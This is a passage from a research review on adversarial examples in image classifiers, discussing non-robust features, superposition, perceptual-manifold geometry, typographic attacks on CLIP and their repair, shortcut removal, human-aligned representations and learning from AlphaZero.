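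The two studies therefore disagree about how adversarial training affects the late layers of a ResNet-18. Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition falls there, while the count by Bereska and colleagues implies that it rises. Gorton and Lewis measured how accurately a few features can rebuild the activations for one picture, whereas Bereska and colleagues measured how evenly activity is spread over all the features across many pictures. Both sets of measurements could be correct, because a network that used more features overall, but needed only a few for each picture, could have a lower reconstruction error and a higher F.

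The tasks also differ. ImageNet is much harder than CIFAR-10, and Bereska and colleagues found that harder tasks shift the effect towards fewer features, so their results might suggest a reduction on ImageNet. Applying both measures to the same networks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the task. Neither measures how much the features' directions overlap, which is what an attacker would exploit.

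The increases are evidence against the claim that robust networks always have less superposition, but they don't refute the weaker claim that interference can make an attack possible. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) defend the weaker claim and describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. They built small linear networks with more classes than dimensions and used the overlaps between classes to calculate the most damaging change to an input. The changes that a gradient attack found pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97.

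That agreement is to be expected, since in a linear network a good gradient attack must end up near the best direction whether or not the features overlap. Their result on transfer is more informative. As separately trained models arranged their features more similarly, the share of attacks that also worked on another model rose from 5% to 98%. Correlations in the data shaped these arrangements, so the result fits well with the suggestion by Ilyas and colleagues that networks share weaknesses because they learn from similar data.

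Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects the two explanations more directly, proposing that adversarial training makes a network discard its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less superposition. Elimadi tested this on the toy model again, with 30 strong features multiplied by 6 and 70 faint ones multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 faint features in every setting, including two where the ordinary models dropped none.

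This outcome was almost certain from the start. The attack could be a tenth as long as an average input, or about 0.9 or more, while a faint feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker could therefore overwhelm any faint feature but barely change a strong one. The toy model also has no class labels, so "non-robust" just means faint, an approximation that Elimadi acknowledges. On real networks, the proposal would have to explain the added features that Bereska and colleagues found, perhaps as new robust features that replace the discarded ones.

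The neuron studies of 2026 also bear on this question, but only indirectly, because they measured how readable neurons are, not how easily networks are fooled. If most neurons have a single main meaning, neurons overlap less than the superposition account assumed, so interference among them is less likely to be the main cause. Overlap could still cause harmful interference in the residual stream, where Linsefors expects to find it. An audit of a neuron's main function could also miss a hundred side effects of 0.005 each, which are large enough for the attack to work. A good test would be to run standard attacks on Cammarata's redesigned image classifier, in which nearly every neuron in the last layer is easy to interpret. If they fool it as easily as they fool older networks, superposition in that layer can't be necessary for the failure.

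### The region that a network calls "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues leave aside both the patterns in the data and the features in the network, and look at the whole set of inputs that a network confidently gives one label. For the class "cat", they define the perceptual manifold as

PM = {x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(cat | x) > 0.9},

where D is the number of colour values, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To draw a sample from this set, they start with random static and adjust it by following the gradient until the network is more than 90% sure that it shows a cat.

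They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. The samples vary by different amounts in different directions, and the variances along perpendicular directions are the eigenvalues λ of their covariance matrix. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ².

If three directions each have a variance of 1, the ratio is 3. If their variances are 100, 1 and 1, the ratio is 102²/10,002, or about 1.04, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

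The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but only about 10 for real photographs of one class. The gap also appears with larger pictures and with networks that aren't trained on fixed labels. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with captions, had ratios above 135,000 out of 150,528, and a caption of random letters gave about the same ratio as "a photo of a bedroom".

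The proposed explanation is that if the region for "cat" extends in almost every direction, any photograph of a dog or a truck will be close to it. To show this, Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model in which the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random. The expected squared distance from a random picture to it is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1, so each dimension that the region lacks adds 1/6. When d is small, the squared distance is about 3,072/6, or roughly 500. When the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions, the distance falls to about 50.

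That is a large drop, but an attacker who changes each colour value by up to 8/255 can move the image a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. The toy model therefore explains why a region with more dimensions should be closer, but not why it should be close enough to reach with an invisible change.

Measurements on real networks are better evidence. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the most robust. The squared distance from static to the region was about 600 at the lowest dimension and fell towards zero as the dimension increased. Distances from real photographs were slightly smaller and followed the same trend.

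This is a correlation, and adversarial training might lower the dimension and raise robustness separately. A direct test would be to reduce the dimension by some other means. If robust accuracy didn't improve, dimension would not be the cause. The results for one of the 18 networks suggest that the two are not closely linked. It had a robust accuracy of 43%, yet its region for "frog" had a participation ratio of 3,016, nearly as high as in a network with no robustness.

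Most of the samples look like static, whichever network they come from, but in a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, some samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer" are recognisable as those animals. These classes had participation ratios of only 140, 133 and 80. A slightly less robust network produced recognisable dogs and horses at ratios of about 300.

### Is the comparison fair to the machine?

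The figure of 3,060 describes everything the network accepts as a cat, while the figure of 10 describes only photographs of cats. People also recognise cats in drawings, in badly faded prints and on televisions with poor reception. A fairer comparison would use every picture that people confidently call a cat, but nobody can follow a gradient through a person's visual system to find them.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If a shrunken photograph of a cat fills a quarter of a picture and random static fills the rest, people would still call it a cat, at least in a picture larger than CIFAR-10's. Suppose the colour values in the photographs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the photographs alone have a participation ratio of 10. A collection of such pictures then has a participation ratio of about 230, which is close to the most robust networks' 250 but far below 3,060.

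The published participation ratio depends on the search's starting point as well as on the network. The samples begin as static, which varies in every dimension, and the search stops as soon as the network is confident. A small change is enough for an ordinary network, so most of the static remains and the ratio stays high. If the search had started from photographs of trucks, it would have produced slightly altered trucks, with a ratio close to that of ordinary photographs.

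Even so, the samples are strong evidence that the network and people differ in what they count as a cat. An ordinary network assigns more than 90% probability to "cat" for some patches of static that no person would call cats. It has no "none of these" option, but it could spread its probability over all ten classes instead. There is much weaker support for the claim that people's region for "cat" has only 10 or 20 dimensions.

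### Explaining one particular error

All three explanations could be true of the same failure. Suppose an attack makes a network label a photograph of a dog as a truck. The attack might add a faint pattern that is correlated with trucks in the training data. The pattern might slightly activate a hundred features that overlap with the network's feature for trucks. A small change might be enough because the region of inputs that the network labels "truck" extends close to every photograph.

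Salvatore and colleagues are less conciliatory, and regard accepting non-robust features as giving up on making machines see as people do. They also argue that these features alone can't explain why the whole region shrinks in robust networks. This argument has some merit. A network that merely ignored a faint pattern would accept a picture whatever that pattern looked like, so the region would stay just as wide in that direction. For the region to shrink, the network's confidence must also stay low until the picture contains something more substantial. The explanations do conflict when their supporters present one as the main cause, and adversarial bugs are a problem for anyone who attributes every failure to patterns in the data.

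The geometric account is the least helpful in explaining why the model classified this dog as a truck. It applies equally to every photograph and every wrong label, so it explains why the attack could cause an error but not why it caused this one.

The superposition account could give a much more specific explanation. In principle, an investigator could list the features that the attack activated, multiply each feature's activation by that feature's overlap with the truck feature, and check that the products add up to the change in the score. Removing the largest contributors should then bring back the label "dog". However, a list of a hundred contributions of 0.005 is hard to understand, even though it is accurate. The method also depends on a reliable dictionary of features, and dictionaries tend to be least reliable on strange inputs.

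An investigator can already apply the non-robust-feature account to a single picture, using the method of Crawford and colleagues. The investigator retrains the network a few times from different starting weights and tests the copies on the altered picture of the dog. If the copies also classify it as a truck, the attack has probably changed a pattern that such networks learn from the data. If they still classify it as a dog, the attack has exploited a weakness of the original network, and a slight crop or rotation may correct the label.

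Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as networks rely on non-robust features. That seems too strong, because anyone can understand the explanation "The picture contains a faint pattern that usually goes with trucks," and the copies provide a way to check it. But a person who accepts this explanation still can't tell by looking whether the next photograph contains the pattern.

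## Closing the gap by changing the model or teaching people

When a network relies on a pattern that people can't see, engineers can try to change the network, or people can try to learn the pattern. Changing the network is easiest when the cause of an error is visible and confined to a small part of the network, as when a written label makes it ignore the object behind the label.

### A written label that overrides the object

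CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with captions, turns both into vectors. To classify a photograph x, a user writes one caption for each class, and the answer is the class c with the highest

cos(I(x), T("a photo of a c")),

where I(x) is the picture's vector and T is the caption's.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined CLIP's neurons one at a time. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, the printed word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". OpenAI reported that activating this neuron with dollar signs could make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder describes the model classifying an apple as an "iPod" when somebody put a handwritten note with that word in front of it.

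These typographic attacks need only pen and paper. The idea came from studying how the model works. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks after the team found that it used text to classify pictures. People have a mild form of the same weakness. They are slower to name the colour of ink when it spells the name of a different colour, but they rarely mistake an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod.

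### Disabling the attention heads that read

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the parts of CLIP that recognize written words in pictures. The model divides a picture into patches and adds one extra position, the class token, which gathers information from the patches through attention heads and yields the picture's final vector. Linear probes on the class token could barely identify a written word in the early layers. Their accuracy rose sharply in the second half of the network and ended above 99%, whereas information about the object built up gradually. This pattern suggested that a few later heads were responsible for recognizing the words.

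Hufe and colleagues added text to 10,000 photographs and scored each head by the share of its attention that went to the text:

share = (attention to patches with text) / (attention to all patches).

They then went down the list from the highest score, zeroing each head's contribution to the class token. They kept a head disabled if this improved accuracy on attacked pictures. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures would have fallen by a full percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. The procedure involves no retraining and disabled at most about 10% of the heads.

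To confirm that these heads caused the errors, the researchers varied how much attention the heads paid to the patches. More attention made the attacks stronger, and less made them weaker.

Disabling the heads raised accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points across five sizes of CLIP and three collections of photographs with real written labels. Accuracy on ordinary pictures mostly stayed within one point of the original, and the largest loss was 1.74 points, for one model identifying types of aircraft. In a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin cancer, written text had lowered accuracy by up to 22 points, and disabling the heads recovered up to 19.

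The repaired model is worse at reading, which is why Hufe and colleagues call it dyslexic.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (November 2026) chose the heads differently in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They trained a separate dictionary of features for each head and looked for heads whose features responded to pictures with nothing in common except text. To limit the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures, they also tried disabling a head only when its output was much larger than its usual output for pictures without text. The table gives accuracies averaged over five models for two of the collections of labelled objects.

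| Repair | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% |
| Heads chosen by their features, always disabled | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% |
| The same heads, disabled only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% |

For the largest model, disabling the heads only when needed cut the loss on ordinary pictures from 2.9 points to 0.4.

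The repair helps much less in chatbots that can process pictures, because they draw on all the patches, not just the class token. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, found the reading heads in under a minute by testing random directions in each head. In seven of these chatbots, disabling the heads improved answers about attacked pictures by 0 to 1.7 points.

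Nobody has tested these repairs against an attacker who knows about them, so the accuracies above may be too optimistic. Hufe and colleagues consider such a test infeasible because an attacker can't follow a gradient through written text, but an attacker could still try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works. The repairs also depend on reading being fairly separate from the network's other skills. Attacks that make invisible changes to colour values seem to exploit patterns that the network uses to recognise objects, so disabling those patterns would probably damage recognition.

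### Using concepts to find and remove shortcuts

Many errors come from shortcuts, patterns that accompany a class in the training pictures but aren't part of it, like the snow behind the wolves. Researchers used to find shortcuts by looking at many explanations. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes an automatic search of the connections between concepts in an image classifier. The search showed that the classifier relied on graffiti to recognise freight cars and bird feeders to recognise hummingbirds. It could also distinguish these shortcuts from concepts that often appear with a class but don't affect the classifier's answer.

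*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) also studies freight cars. Its method, which edits one feature of a picture and checks whether the label changes, identified rail tracks as another shortcut. One round of retraining with edited pictures raised average accuracy across pictures with and without tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%, removing about a fifth of the errors.

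In a collection of skin photographs, coloured stickers appear beside harmless moles, so a classifier can learn that a sticker means "harmless". *S²COPE* (2026) presents a system that generated concepts such as "orange circular marker" without being told about the stickers. The researchers used these concepts to remove most of the affected pictures, then retrained the classifier. Adding a sticker to a picture of a cancer that the classifier had correctly identified made it miss the cancer 74.9% of the time before retraining and 59.9% afterwards. The concept was correct and easy to understand, but the retrained classifier would still be dangerous.

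Another way is to train a network to look in the right place. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, had a language model list the visible parts of each kind of object, such as a bird's wings and beak, and had a second model find those parts in 1,500 pictures. They then adjusted the classifier so that its relevance map Φ, which rates each location from 0 to 1, was high on the named parts and low elsewhere:

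loss = −0.5 × (average of log Φ on the parts) − 1.2 × (average of log(1 − Φ) elsewhere).

A further term kept the classifier's answers close to the original ones. The new maps fit objects better, but this is weak evidence because the researchers trained the network to produce such maps. Better evidence comes from ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong. On classes that weren't used in the adjustment, average accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 8.0 points. On ordinary pictures it rose by about 0.4 points.

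Most of this gain may come from ignoring the background rather than from the named parts. In one comparison, a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 16.1% to 26.1% with named parts, but it reached 24.1% with a plain outline of the whole object.

Researchers can also write human concepts into rules, such as "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, searched for small changes to pictures that made a network break such rules, then trained it on the altered pictures. They tested this on traffic signs with small coloured rectangles that gave away the class. One network scored 0.132 out of 1 on pictures without the rectangles. Ordinary adversarial training raised its score to 0.926, and training with the rules raised it to 0.939. Across five networks, the rules added between 0 and 0.02. They also usually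 left the network weaker against standard attacks.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several repairs under the same conditions. Methods based on explanations generally did better than others, and retraining the network on edited pictures was the most reliable. However, many methods require someone to mark which training pictures contain the shortcut, and an automatic tool for this worked poorly when exceptions, such as wolves without snow, were rare. When there are very few exceptions, researchers also can't reliably tell which repair has worked.

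### Why robust networks are easier to interpret

Adversarial training doesn't require anyone to identify the faulty pattern first. It also makes networks somewhat easier to understand. An ordinary classifier's gradient looks like noise when drawn as a picture. In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues showed that the gradient of an adversarially trained classifier tends to follow the outlines of the object. When they made much larger changes to a picture to push an adversarially trained network towards another class, people could often see that class emerging too.

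An approximation helps explain this. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the i-th colour value. An attacker who may change each value by ε can increase the loss by about ε · |gᵢ| at each one, so

worst-case loss ≈ L(x) + ε · Σ |gᵢ|.

Adversarial training therefore penalises a network for being sensitive to colour values, so the network does best to keep only the sensitivity that greatly improves its accuracy. A faint pattern that an attacker can reverse is no longer useful. But an ear that differs from its background by 60/255 still differs by at least 44/255 after the attacker has changed both by 8/255. The patterns the network still uses tend to be strong enough for people to see.

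Losing the faint patterns lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs if they were useful. Tsipras and colleagues illustrated this with a simple classification task. One strong feature agrees with the correct label 95% of the time. Many faint features, say 10,000, each average +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging them together reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each faint feature by 0.06 toward the other class reverses the sign of the average, and a classifier that relies on it is then almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

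No classifier can avoid this trade-off in their example. They proved that if the strong feature is right with probability p and a classifier's ordinary error rate is e, then

robust accuracy ≤ e · p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of 1% can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

Real photographs may not impose such a limit. People recognise them accurately and are barely affected by small changes. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured the distances between CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes. Even the closest pair differed by about 0.21 in some colour value, more than three times the 0.063 at which attacks on both pictures could make them identical. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those pictures is therefore possible in principle, but current training methods don't produce one. The best robust network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard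 is still about six percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary network.

Hadi Salman and colleagues found in 2020 that robust ImageNet classifiers were often better than standard ones as starting points for learning new tasks, despite their lower accuracy on ImageNet. The link between recognisable gradients and robustness seems to work in both directions. Roy Ganz and colleagues later trained networks to have such gradients and found that they became more robust. But recognisable gradients don't guarantee robustness, as the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence showed.

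### Training on human judgements of similarity

Adversarial training teaches a network which changes to ignore, but not how people organise what they see. Researchers can measure that organisation with the odd-one-out task, in which a person picks the one of three pictures that fits least well. Given a dog, a fish and a truck, most people would probably pick the truck, because the other two are animals.

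A network can do the task without producing any labels. Researchers compare its vectors for the three pictures, and the odd one out is the picture left over from the most similar pair. If S is the similarity between two vectors,

P(truck is odd) = exp(S_dog,fish) / [exp(S_dog,fish) + exp(S_dog,truck) + exp(S_fish,truck)].

With similarities of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, the probability is 0.63 for the truck, 0.23 for the fish and 0.14 for the dog.

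In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used this task to change how networks represent pictures. They argue that networks capture similarities between closely related things, such as dog breeds, but not broader relationships. For example, one network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits that shared their colour, texture or background.

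People's judgements are expensive to collect, so the researchers first made a teacher. They took a large vision model and learned a linear transformation of its vectors that matched an existing collection of human answers, including how uncertain people were. The teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of new triplets, close to the 66.7% that they estimated was possible given how much people vary. They then sorted ImageNet pictures into clusters with the teacher's vectors, drew large numbers of triplets from them and had the teacher answer. Finally, they trained other networks to match the teacher's three probabilities, p, with their own, q, by minimising

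Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

To test the result, they collected new human judgements at three levels. The training helped most with triplets from very different categories. The networks chose the same picture as most people in 36% to 57% of these cases before the training and in 66% to 69% afterwards. Two people agreed only 62% of the time.

That doesn't mean the networks understood the pictures better than people do. Suppose 70% of people choose the truck and 30% choose the fish. Two randomly chosen people agree with each other 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a network that always picks the truck agrees with the majority every time.

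The networks' uncertainty also became more human. On the broad comparisons, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from almost zero to about 0.5. In the new representations, the lizards were closer to other animals. These representations also helped with other tasks. When the networks learned new classes from one example each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons.

### Does human-like similarity stop attacks?

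Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that accuracy on ImageNet-A rose for every network, by up to 9.5 points. But nobody altered those pictures to fool a particular network, so the result doesn't show that the networks can resist an attacker.

One reason to doubt that they could is that the odd-one-out training arranges the vectors of ordinary photographs relative to one another but doesn't limit how far a photograph's vector can move when somebody changes each colour value by 8/255. A network could place every dog near every other animal and still move a dog's vector to the trucks after a change that small.

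Earlier experiments fit this expectation. In 2019, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained classifiers on the full spread of people's answers to each CIFAR-10 picture instead of a single correct label. The classifiers did better on unfamiliar pictures and against the one-step gradient-sign attack, but a stronger, many-step attack still defeated them.

Joel Dapello and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2022. They trained networks to match recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, which made the networks behave more like people and resist attacks better. Human-like representations may therefore help, depending on what researchers match and how. But no result so far shows that matching human similarity judgements can replace training on attacked pictures.

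### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

All these methods use the human way of seeing as the target. In chess, the machine is much stronger, so it makes more sense to teach the person. Lisa Schut and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tried this with AlphaZero in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

They started with positions in which AlphaZero had considered several continuations and strongly preferred one. For each position, they searched for a sparse direction in the network's activations along which the preferred continuation scored higher than the rejected ones. Such a direction might represent a plan, but it might also be meaningless or represent something people already know.

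Two tests reduced the number of candidates. To check that a concept was teachable, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. The weaker version had to improve more on new positions of the same kind than it did after training on unrelated ones. To check that the concept was new, they compared activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from human games, and kept the concept only if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's activations than from the human ones.

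Four leading grandmasters then each studied a few of these concepts in three stages. First, they chose moves in several positions without any feedback. Next, they saw AlphaZero's preferred moves and continuations for those positions. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. They received no names or verbal descriptions of the concepts.

All four grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero more often in the last stage than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each stage had only a dozen or so positions, so the smallest gain amounts to about one extra correct move. No control group of grandmasters studied unrelated positions, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from getting used to the task or to AlphaZero's style. The score measures agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the grandmasters later won more games.

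A much larger study of Go suggests that people can learn from a superhuman program. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. Players' moves improved markedly after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017, and players made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation. The study shows a lasting change in real games, although it was not a controlled experiment.

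These results weaken the claim that people cannot grasp machine concepts. But the grandmasters learned from examples, and a player who can find the right move may still be unable to explain it. Chess is also unusually well suited to this kind of learning, because AlphaZero can generate the moves that would follow from each choice. An image classifier produces no comparable sequence to help people understand the faint pattern that led it to label an image "truck".

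### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed new words as another way to teach people a machine's concepts. In a follow-up later in 2025, Hewitt and colleagues trained words for properties such as flattery, wrong answers and short answers. As in their earlier experiment with "good", they changed only each new word's vector. They then asked the model what each word meant.

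A model could easily make up a definition, so the researchers tested each one by replacing the new word with its definition and checking whether the model still produced the same kind of answer. Some definitions passed. The test is useful for checking whether a definition works on the model, but one that works may still not make sense to a person.

In one case, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that the researchers had trained to produce very short answers. Asking for "a lack answer" did make the answers shorter, although few people would guess that from the word. Hewitt and colleagues call such expressions machine-only synonyms. These synonyms show that the same English word can mean different things to a person and a model, and that people can discover the difference and learn to use it, much as they learn that a foreign word has an unexpected meaning.

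These experiments used only properties that people already understood, which made the results easy to check. The experiments don't settle the harder question of whether the method can teach people a concept that is new to them.

### A real pattern or an artefact?

Changing the model and teaching people both assume that we know which is mistaken. The philosopher Cameron Buckner questioned this assumption in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. Ilyas and colleagues had shown that non-robust features help networks classify new photographs correctly, and Buckner argued that these features might be real patterns that human senses miss. If so, training networks to ignore them could discard knowledge, especially in sciences where people's intuitions are poor.

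Buckner also described the possibility that the features are artefacts of the interaction between the data and the system that processes them. Buckner's example is lens flare, the bright spots that appear when sunlight enters a camera. The spots aren't objects in the scene, but the camera isn't broken. Someone who understands lens flare can use it to work out where the sun was, while others may report strange lights in the sky. Buckner therefore thinks that discarding non-robust features would lose useful information, but that using them without understanding them would be dangerous, and calls for a theory of the artefacts that deep learning produces.

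Buckner compares the problem with Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman asked what justifies expecting those emeralds to be green.

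The training photographs leave a similar choice. Dogs in them have ears and snouts but also some faint pattern of colour values, and both predict the label. Buckner considers this a deeper riddle than "grue", because a philosopher invented "grue" and nobody would use it, whereas networks do predict successfully with non-robust features.

Goodman's own answer was to prefer terms that have worked well in past predictions, which he called entrenched. This favours ears, since people have recognised dogs by them for thousands of years, in all kinds of light and from all angles. A non-robust feature may have a record of success on only one collection of photographs. But if entrenchment were the only standard, nobody could replace a familiar concept with a better one, and science has done that many times.

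A more useful reply is to test whether the pattern still works when the conditions change. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* tested this by changing how networks learn, and the features lost much of their usefulness. This suggests that the features are artefacts, at least for the networks and photographs in that study. Mouton and colleagues' biomedical results are mixed, since non-robust features raised accuracy on clean medical images but usually lowered it on degraded ones. Salvatore and colleagues want machines that see as people do. That is a reasonable goal for a system that works with people, but it doesn't show that the patterns are unreal.

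Human perception has artefacts too, such as the yellow people see when a screen mixes red and green light. Colour vision is still useful, and we know roughly when it misleads us and can use an instrument when it matters. We don't yet have comparable knowledge of non-robust features.

### When a disagreement counts against the machine

A disagreement counts against the machine when something other than the machine's answer shows that the person is right. The altered photograph of a dog is a clear case, because someone photographed a dog and changing the colour values by 8/255 afterwards didn't change the subject. The faint pattern may well be common in photographs of trucks, but here it led to the false answer "truck". The machine was also wrong about the apple with the "iPod" note, unless the user had asked what was written on it.

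When a category depends on human judgement, such as whether a remark is insulting, people's answers are most of the evidence. Even then, a model's disagreement with people means little if they can't do the task or don't agree with one another. In the data that Xu and colleagues analysed, people didn't reliably beat chance at 11 of the 65 levels of distortion, so their answers on those pictures can't be used to correct a network that answers differently.

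When a person and a machine disagree, the disagreement counts against the person if independent outcomes support the machine, including under new conditions. AlphaZero's moves pass this test because they win games against strong opponents. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Given photographs from one man and one woman, it gave the man's the higher score for "male" about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had known of no way to do this, but medical records could confirm the answers. Training the network to ignore the features it used just because no doctor could see them would have been wrong.

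Success on one collection of data isn't enough. Delzer and Bender cite a network for detecting pneumonia that had learned to recognise the markers particular hospitals put on their X-rays. Some hospitals treated more pneumonia patients than others, so the markers predicted the disease, and the network would have looked accurate when tested on X-rays from the same hospitals. At a hospital with different markers, a doctor would have been right to ignore them.

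It also matters whether anyone has a reason to deceive the system. Researchers may be able to rely on a faint pattern in retinal photographs to study how men's and women's eyes differ, because nobody gains by altering the photographs. If an insurer used a similar pattern to set prices, customers or clinics might have a reason to alter the photographs, and a doctor would see nothing wrong with them.
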